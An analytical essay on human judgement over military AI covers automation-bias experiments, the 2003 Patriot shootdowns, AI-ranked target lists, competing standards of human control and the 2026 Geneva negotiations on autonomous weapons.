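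Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw carefully chosen explanations from a human expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

These results conflict with DARPA's summary of its programme, which reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' detailed comparison deserves more weight, though it involved judging beer reviews, a task very different from targeting.

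*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

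That last finding is weaker than it may sound. It comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and their results varied so much that the comparison could have missed a real effect of explanations in some settings. It also concerns overall performance, which improved in the example of 1,000 recommendations even though operators accepted more wrong recommendations. Finally, the experiments predate today's language models, whose advice reads very differently from a list of highlighted words.

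A clearer finding was that the combination depends on who is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, working together beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, their involvement made its results worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
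| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for claim 7, because a force has most reason to buy a recogniser when it outperforms the force's analysts, and those analysts are the least likely to know which of the recogniser's labels to reject.

### Soldiers, cadets and aircraft silhouettes

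Researchers studying military tasks have looked more at advice in general than at explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Each person gave an answer within seconds, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

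People with the least background in AI, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. A short course on AI might therefore make recruits more inclined to follow its advice, though the survey compared different people rather than tracking the same people through training.

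In May 2025 a follow-up gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the wings and tail against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The estimates for wrong advice alone were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, attitudes and other differences.

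The cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did, averaging 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with the public's 0.59. Attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. These results are good evidence that a trust questionnaire cannot replace measuring reliance.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest it was the cadets' military and AI education but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, which gave the public a sensible reason to take advice. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but volunteers from a military academy in 2025 could differ in other ways from online respondents in 2022.

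Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem for any force that depends on a good recogniser, but the figure is probably too high. The cadets must have had about 520 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so the 45% seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

Participants saw no explanation, but they were told that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched members of the public. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets learned nothing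 true about its quality from the description. The result does show that a statement about testing can change what trained users do. A force that describes a recogniser as "extensively tested" therefore needs to have run trials in the right conditions.

Advice that was wrong half the time may also have kept the cadets alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A cadet who had watched a recogniser be right 500 times in a row might be less careful the next time.

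Australian research gives the most direct evidence that explanations can help with a military task. With money from a defence technology fund, researchers developed a way to extract an AI planner's reasoning and present it to commanders. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that, in a series of experiments, people did better on a resource-allocation task and trusted the AI more with these explanations than without them. The work led to a further three-year project on maritime intelligence.

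The university's summary does not give the number of participants, the size of the improvement or the rate at which people accepted bad plans, so it cannot show whether they relied on the AI more appropriately or just relied on it more. Explanations might plausibly help more with planning than with recognition, because a planner's reasons can be easier to check. If an AI planner says it chose the second medical team because it is closer, a commander can check the distance on a map. An analyst who sees that a recogniser has highlighted the long load on a truck knows where to look, but still has to work out whether the load is a launch tube.

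### Two aircraft, one missile system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot used programmed criteria, not a neural network, so an accurate explanation of its reasons was technically possible. The two cases can therefore help in examining whether such an explanation would have helped real operators under pressure.

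The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, killing both men in the Tornado.

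The inquiry found many contributing causes. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, so a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

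An explanation of the classification might have read "flight path matches an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply". This would have accurately described what the computer had done, and it would probably have made the crew more confident in the mistake. The classification criteria were too broad, and a description of how a system applied its criteria does not reveal that kind of fault.

Other information could have been more useful, as these invented messages illustrate.

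| Message on the screen | Likely effect |
| --- | --- |
| "Flight path matches an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply" | Would have seemed to confirm the symbol |
| "One IFF mode not checked: codes not loaded" | Would have shown that the missing reply was weaker evidence than it looked |
| "An aircraft descending towards the air base would also match" | Would have given the crew a second possibility to check |
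| "If the track levels out, the classification will change" | Would have given them a reason to wait, if they could afford the risk |

The last message is closest to the inquiry's view that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and one minute is little time to weigh four messages. The inquiry board thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace, which would have come from other radars and units rather than from Patriot's software, would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

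The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the shootdowns, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, where they could not fire.

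The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the jet.

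The official American account differs in emphasis. In a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, US Central Command's investigators say one battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to a coordination centre, which also recorded it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. If one battery's report had influenced the others, or the same interference had misled more than one radar, the three matching reports were much weaker evidence than they would have seemed to anyone in that chain.

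An explanation of the missile label might have helped here if it had shown how weak or inconsistent the radar signal was. But the officer more urgently needed to know what his order would do. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the moment. A display that read "automatic mode: launchers will fire when ready" would have told him. Directive 3000.09's modest rules for interfaces already cover this kind of information about the system's status and next action, which is separate from the reasons for the missile label.

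Hawley blames the Army's attitude to the system more than any individual. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust the automatic mode without question and reduced crews' training and experience. He had warned about the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. According to SpaceNews, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, that equipment for identifying friendly forces had performed poorly, and that nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

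An on-screen explanation would have had to compete with all of this. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a mistake lies with senior officers, even when it looks like one operator's automation bias.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. An explanation that made them more willing to accept the system's output might have saved the passengers, but the same effect on the Patriot crew would have made matters worse. A designer who cannot know in advance whether the system will be right needs an aid that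 helps the operator tell when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Attempts to make people check

Bansal and colleagues tried showing people evidence for and against the AI's answer. When the AI classified a review as positive, the screen highlighted the most positive words in one colour and the most negative in another. In a pilot study, this seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but it helped less when the AI was right. The team then built an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low.

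The adaptive version was well targeted. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with the confidence score alone, even when a person had picked the evidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Doubting an answer does not give someone the skill to find the right one, and people had no warning of the eighth mistake because the AI made it with high confidence.

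For the truck, an equivalent display would show the long load as evidence for a launcher and the absence of stabilising jacks as evidence against. It might make an analyst hesitate, but the analyst would then need a better image, another sensor or the patrol's report about the quarry to decide correctly.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. They then cannot copy it, and if the two answers differ, they know that something needs checking. In both aircraft surveys every participant decided first, so the surveys cannot show how much the order helped. People who have committed to a wrong answer may also become reluctant to change it. The remedy is possible only if the operator can see the raw evidence and has time to judge it, whereas the Patriot crew saw a symbol that already identified the object as a missile.

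Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, say the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to understand can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Designers can divide a task between person and system, giving each part to whichever does it better, instead of having a person check every output. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis tested this, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. For example, a recogniser might search thousands of images for vehicles while analysts identify the few that matter. This would at least leave the analysts with a decision they are trained to make.

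The Army's remedies after 2003 were mostly about people and procedures. It increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like the two shootdowns into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he reported that training had not become much longer and that crews rotated out of the job before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

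### Measuring it for a particular system

A certifier who wants evidence for claim 7 could ask for a trial that reports both acceptance rates, with the analysts who will use the recogniser, under realistic time pressure, with and without explanations. The trial would need enough wrong labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 50% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 36 wrong labels in each group. Detecting the difference between 8% and 18% takes about 170. (Like the calculation for the truck trials, both figures assume independence.)

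A good recogniser will not make that many mistakes by itself. If it calls one truck in 10,000 a launcher, testers would have to show it 360,000 trucks to collect 36 false labels, so in practice they would have to plant them. But a session in which every tenth label is false would teach analysts to be suspicious, and they would check labels more carefully than they would after a month of correct ones. A better trial would hide a few false labels in weeks of routine work on a training network, where no label can lead to an attack. That would take much longer than an afternoon with volunteers, but it would test analysts when they are most likely to miss a mistake.

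## Human judgement over the use of force

A trial with planted errors can show how often analysts catch a recogniser's mistakes. Defence policies also call for a person to exercise judgement or control over an attack. An operator could make the right decision 95% of the time without exercising either, by approving whatever an accurate machine recommends. Governments and campaigners use three main phrases for the human role and disagree about how much a person must understand to fill it.

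### Three phrases for the human role

The American standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force with any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The people who authorise and operate the weapon must act in line with the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but, as Just Security explains, nobody has to control it constantly. The standard rules out a weapon that leaves nobody room for judgement. It doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of information, and it doesn't ban any class of weapon outright.

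Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013, and Human Rights Watch still uses it, most recently in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants governments to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The phrase is therefore meant to separate lawful weapons from unlawful ones. "Control" also seems to demand more than "judgement". A commander who thinks carefully before launching a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement, but cannot control what the missile does after launch.

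The UK prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2022 policy on defence AI opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life. "Involvement" is the weakest of the three nouns, since even a person who presses a button without looking at the screen is involved. But the British phrase also covers design and testing, where people make many of the choices that determine what a weapon will attack.

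Just Security points out that the American standard has no formal or agreed definition, and considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. The United States has defended the vagueness as deliberate. Its mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. That is reasonable. A ship's gun crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while staff planning to bomb a bridge may have days, and one rule for both would be either useless or impossible to follow.

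But a flexible standard can still specify what it depends on. It could require, for example, that the longer a weapon searches for targets, the smaller the area it may search. Without such a rule, an official can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate after the event. Governments can also agree on a term without changing any of their weapons. According to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with the law, but its delegate wants each state to decide what forms that control takes.

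### A ranked list approved in seconds

Suppose a program ranks 100 people as possible targets. An officer sees a name, a score and a short file for each person and takes 20 seconds to approve or reject the target, so the whole list takes about 33 minutes.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although a sample check had found the program wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the program is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must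 examine every target independently.

In both accounts, a person approved each attack, so the statement that a human made the decision is consistent with either. The accounts differ over what that person did before approving the attack. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct because Israel has not published the approval records.

Even less is public about the 2026 war in Iran. Just Security treats the war as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after forces aim and fire their weapons, but doesn't link AI to particular strikes. The Pentagon's general assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions doesn't include how long reviewers had or what evidence they saw. More widely, Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

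None of the three standards fits the list well. The American one belongs to a directive that seems to leave out decision-support software. If the directive did apply, compliance would depend on whether 20 seconds can be "appropriate". Campaigners would say that such an approval is not meaningful control, but the prohibitions they propose cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and here an officer intervenes 100 times. British policy does cover decision support, and the officer is certainly involved, so the remaining question is whether that involvement suits the context.

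### A swarm whose target has scattered

Just Security describes the opposite difficulty, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. People had time to judge the target properly, but the formation has broken up to seek cover by the time the drones arrive.

The area in which the tanks might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw them:

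area = π × (speed × time)²

At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel 2 kilometres in four minutes, so the tanks must be within an area of about 13 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they could be 10 kilometres away, and the area grows to about 314 square kilometres. The larger area may contain other armoured vehicles that the commander never considered, perhaps including some whose crews want to surrender.

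According to Just Security, a search for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the operator's "specific target group", even if the drones stayed within their assigned area.

The diplomats discussing these weapons in Geneva have come closer to an answer. On the last evening of their September 2026 session, the chair recorded how the group understood a similar phrase in its text, "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

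Drones that had tracked each tank continuously since reconnaissance found the formation could still attack the group that people chose. But if the drones have lost track of the tanks and attack any tank they find in 314 square kilometres, they are choosing targets within a category. The chair's explanation classifies the weapon and identifies when people no longer choose the target, but it does not prohibit the weapon.

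The chair also stressed that the classification depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon's categories work differently in practice. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each engagement, so forces reportedly use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons. On the chair's reading, they might still count as autonomous. The difference matters because a commander under pressure could drop an approval step that exists only in procedure.

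An explanation would contribute little once the swarm has arrived. If the drones have lost radio contact, nobody can read it. Even with a good connection, a correct heat map of a tank's turret would show the operator that the object was a tank, but not whether it belonged to the formation the commander chose. Limits set before launch are more useful precautions. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the Geneva group, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of attacks that the weapon may make by itself. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

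A commander sending a drone swarm against tanks could authorise attacks on at most 12 tanks, within 2 kilometres of their reported position, during the ten minutes after the swarm arrives, and order the drones to return if they find nothing. Testers could check whether the swarm obeys each of these limits. The commander would still have to decide whether the limits were tight enough, but would know exactly what they were.

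The table applies the plain wording of each standard to the two cases.

| Standard | Ranked list approved in seconds | Swarm after the formation has scattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The directive seems not to apply. If it did, the result would depend on whether 20 seconds is "appropriate". | Unclear. People judged the original formation, and the drones would be looking for what is left of it. |
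| Meaningful human control | A rushed approval is hard to call control, but the proposed bans are aimed at weapons that act without approval. | Fails if the drones can search freely. Tight limits and a way to recall them would make it arguable. |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | An officer is involved. The standard gives no test of whether that is enough. | People were involved in design, planning and launch. The same difficulty arises. |

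### Whether judgement needs reasons

One argument would make the standards more definite by adding a requirement for explanation:

1. To judge an attack is to weigh the grounds for it.
2. A person who cannot know a system's grounds cannot weigh them.
3. So a person who approves an opaque system's recommendation has approved the attack without judging it.

Suppose the fourteenth person on the list has a score of 0.92 and the officer does not know why. The officer can approve or reject the entry, but has no clear basis for either choice. If the officer learned that the score depended mostly on a telephone the person had recently bought second-hand, the officer would have information to weigh and probably a reason to reject the entry.

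The first premise is plausible, but the officer's "grounds" must cover whether this person is a fighter, whether an attack is worth making, and who else is in the building. The software's reasons bear mainly on whether the person is a fighter. An officer who knew nothing about those reasons could still exercise real judgement by rejecting the attack because a family lives upstairs.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the officer has no other evidence that the person is a fighter. A system's grounds for a recommendation are distinct from the grounds for the attack. If a drone has filmed the person firing a rocket launcher, the officer has an excellent reason to consider them a fighter and doesn't need to know how the software arrived at 0.92.

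A system's record is itself a reason to believe it, which is another possible objection to the argument. People rely on instruments they cannot explain, and a radar operator need not understand the physics of an echo. This objection works best for the decision to adopt a system. If the officer knows only that 90% of the entries on a list are correct, every entry has the same support. The officer might reasonably approve all of them or none, but has no basis for approving one person and rejecting another. Reviewing the entries one by one then adds nothing to the earlier decision to use the list, as far as identifying fighters is concerned.

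Scores could help if trials had shown that entries scored 0.92 are correct more often than entries scored 0.70. But an army could then set a threshold in advance and let the software apply it. The officer would be needed to consider other things, such as who is in the building, and 20 seconds is not long to do that.

### Wood's reply: handlers and combat dogs

Wood argues that to use an opaque system responsibly, people need to know when it will work and when it won't, and that they learn this mostly by training with it. He rejects the idea that they generally need explanations. He first groups systems by what people do while the systems are running.

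If nobody supervises the system during a mission, nobody can read its explanations until the mission is over. Explanations before the mission would not help much either, because the system's decisions will depend on details no one knows beforehand, such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of every factor that might matter would be too long to use, while a short list would leave out the combination the system meets.

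Wood sees several dangers in relying on explanations even when a person can intervene. In an example he takes from Rudin, an image classifier produced two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they looked remarkably alike. An operator who has seen a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications for attack, and so fail to notice a bad one. A fuller explanation could avoid some errors, but it would take longer to read and might require a soldier to be a computer scientist as well.

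Wood compares an opaque system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, yet armies have found ways to use dogs responsibly. The dog trains for a long time and works with one handler, who learns when it behaves predictably, when it may surprise people, and when it will predictably misbehave. An animal psychologist may better understand why dogs act as they do, but the handler is likely to be better at predicting what this dog will do next.

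Another example is Wood's own dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing. One means that Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another that he knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it before Wood does. In the second case Wood has to put him on the lead at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. He could truthfully tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the explanation would be useless to anyone without enough experience of Buddy to know what it was faster than.

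He therefore wants armies to think of people as handlers of AI systems who, where possible, train with those systems from development through to deployment. Explanations could undermine this by leading commanders to assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can use another, or that an untrained person can manage one by reading its explanations carefully. Explainability could then become a "check box" that lets a force deploy a system for which it has no competent handler.

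Wood thinks engineers should make systems as explainable as they can, because explanations help them train the systems and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. He also assumes that armies act in good faith, set their systems to avoid false targets even if that means missing real ones, and don't let them keep learning during a mission. He argues that opacity may not matter in some settings. For example, an AI pilot in a dogfight between jets may make manoeuvres nobody can explain, but it is much less likely to attack the wrong kind of object there.

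His historical example is the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. He blames failures of teamwork between people, machines and units, and argues that explaining how the Aegis combat system worked would not have addressed them. The example is less clear than he suggests, because he quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the system, whereas Kahn and colleagues describe a crew that disregarded its correct identification of the airliner. Both accounts support his view that communication failed, but they conflict over whether the crew should have trusted the system more or less.

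### Where the comparison with dogs breaks down

Wood is persuasive about weapons that a crew uses often and in similar conditions, such as the recogniser whose crew knows it fails at dusk. But a handler learns from seeing what the dog does and whether it was right, and an officer who approves names on a list may never find out which people were fighters. After a year, the officer may know which entries the software tends to rank highly, but not which it tends to get wrong.

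Unlike a dog, software can also change overnight, because a contractor can install a retrained recogniser on every workstation in the army. The new model may be better on average but fail in different conditions, so some of what crews have learned will be out of date. A force that relied on Wood's approach would have to treat each substantial update somewhat like the arrival of a new dog and give its crews time to train again. Wood's argument doesn't account for this retraining, and a force that updates its models every week could not realistically do it.

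The dog's handler can also usually see the person the dog is running towards, and can call it back if that person is a child. The handler therefore has grounds for judgement that don't come from the dog. Much of the comparison's appeal depends on this, but an officer looking at a ranked list often has no such grounds.

Designers' explanations can also reach users indirectly. Suppose an engineer uses heat maps, and then tests on edited images, to establish that a recogniser confuses long loads with launch tubes. The crew then needs only the warning "unreliable for trucks with loads over 8 metres", which a person can apply in seconds. This fits Wood's division of labour, but explanation has still contributed to responsible use, because handlers learn of a weakness before they discover it in combat.

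### Checking the target independently

The argument that judgement needs reasons is much weaker if an operator can examine the target without relying on the system. For the truck that resembles a missile launcher, the operator might look at a second photograph or ask a patrol. The recogniser is then used only to decide where to look, and its reasons no longer matter much because the photograph or patrol gives the operator better ones.

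The check must really be independent, though. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people on the list are not fighters. A reviewer who uses separate evidence, such as recent surveillance video, catches eight of these ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the 90 real fighters. The reviewer then approves two wrong entries and 85.5 correct ones on average, so the share of approved entries that are wrong is:

2 / (2 + 85.5) ≈ 2.3%

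Now suppose the reviewer only reads the telephone records that the software used. If the software mistook the new owner of a second-hand phone for its previous owner, the file will look as convincing to the reviewer as it did to the software. A reviewer who catches only one of the ten errors, and rejects just as many real fighters as before, leaves an error share of:

9 / (9 + 85.5) ≈ 9.5%

This is barely better than the original 10%. Both figures are invented, but they show why a policy that requires a person to "verify" each target must also specify what that person should check the target against.

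Independent checking takes time as well. At half an hour per entry, checking the list of 100 would take 50 hours instead of 33 minutes. An army that bought the software to produce targets faster than analysts could examine them has a strong incentive to skip these checks, though its officers need them most.

Sometimes no separate evidence exists. A program may rank someone highly because of a pattern across thousands of calls that no analyst would have noticed. The officer could still ask which calls were used, when they were made, and how the analysts connected the phone to this person. Answering these questions depends more on traceable records than on explaining the model, and the answers can give the officer something to weigh. If the software cannot supply even this, the third step of the argument seems right. The officer has only a score and a general error rate, so the approval is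 a formality on the question of whether the person is a fighter.

The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement than its premises suggest. A person who approves an attack needs reasons to believe that the target is lawful, which can come from the system, its source material or other sources. An explanation of the model is necessary only if the source material and other sources provide no such reasons, and a post-hoc explanation that nobody has shown to be faithful would be a poor substitute for them.

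### A supplier's limit on autonomous weapons

Human control was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. According to Just Security, the dispute was partly about the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

A supplier's ban on using its AI in "fully autonomous" weapons would be only as strict as the definition of that term. A language model that helped to rank 100 people for an officer's approval would fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, however quickly the officer worked. A swarm that attacks a "specific target group" might also fall outside it, if the Pentagon interpreted that phrase broadly. The ban would clearly cover a weapon that searches a large area for any tank and attacks without human approval.

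A supplier worried about approvals given without judgement would have to write different terms, which could require a minimum review time or separate evidence for each target, and reserve a right to audit the records. A defence ministry might well refuse to let a company supervise its targeting this way, and there are good democratic reasons for elected governments to set such rules themselves. But the American government has not yet settled the rules in this case, because the Pentagon's rewrite of the directive containing the definitions is overdue.

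Just Security warns that if companies and citizens misread these terms, they will not understand the consequences of the positions they take. This is more urgent because the dispute is public. Someone who hears that a company has refused to help build "killer robots" could easily assume that people will scrutinise every target its model recommends.

### What the Geneva text requires people to understand

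Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of governmental experts worked on elements for a possible new instrument. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement.

The December 2025 draft does not use the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable", but it contains related duties. It would prohibit using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should conduct realistic tests and train operators and those in the chain of command so that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias.

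By early September 2026 the draft had a new paragraph, 40(c), under which systems should be predictable, explainable and traceable. The automatic transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), shows that even the paragraph's supporters wanted different things. Spain called the three properties cornerstones of compliance with the law. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones, defended predictability and reliability as common sense for any responsible user, but did not mention explainability in that passage.

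Australia proposed that systems be "adequately" predictable and explainable, with enough explainability to inform the human judgement that keeps an attack lawful. This is a moderate version of the argument that judgement needs reasons. It would require more explanation where the operator has little other information, and less where a second sensor can resolve the question. Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently".

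The British delegation suggested that the paragraph's second sentence require a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. That requirement would have gone further than the ministry's JSP 936, which states that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision. The delegate observed that none of the disputed terms has a distinct legal meaning. She took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, and proposed treating it as part of explainability.

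Combining the two would have been a mistake, because a system can have complete records and still be unexplained. "Decision logic" is also as ambiguous as "logic" in the US Senate's clause on records. A state could agree to the term without knowing whether it had promised to record the rules around a network or the computation inside it.

Utrecht University, an observer, tried to avoid the dispute over labels by arguing that the draft already covered most of these ideas elsewhere. In its view, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covers predictability, the provisions on testing and bias cover reliability, and the duty to make sure that people understand a system's capabilities and effects covers explainability. The exception was traceability, for which Utrecht proposed a sentence saying that states should keep enough records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon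 functioned.

Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates in a statement of 4 September to preserve the provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. The group adopted its report that night without any reference to the four properties. Human Rights Watch blames changes that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

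The idea of understanding remained when the chair presented the result to the convention's parties a few days later. The chair described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A force could gain this understanding of the weapon from trials and training without being able to explain any individual output. The table compares the three stages.

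| Idea | Draft of December 2025 | Draft debated in early September 2026 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Capabilities, limits and anticipated effects, through tests and training | Kept | Kept for use and anticipated effects, in the chair's summary |
| Predictability | No explicit term, but a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Explicit term added | Explicit term removed |
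| Explainability | No explicit term, but understandable interfaces | Explicit term added | Explicit term removed |
| Traceability | No explicit term; states must have ways to investigate incidents | Explicit term added | Explicit term removed |

Human Rights Watch is right that the final text is weaker than the draft under discussion that week. It is less of a step back from the December draft, which contained none of the four deleted words. Removing "traceability" probably weakened the text most, because little else in it could serve the same purpose.

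The wording on the human role also changed. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch urged delegates to put "human" before both nouns, but the chair and the Turkish delegate later spoke of "control and human judgment". Read literally, the later wording does not specify who or what exercises control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data, which would limit how far one country could check another's claims to understand its weapons.

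The text is not binding. In November the convention's parties met for their seventh review conference to decide what should follow it. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

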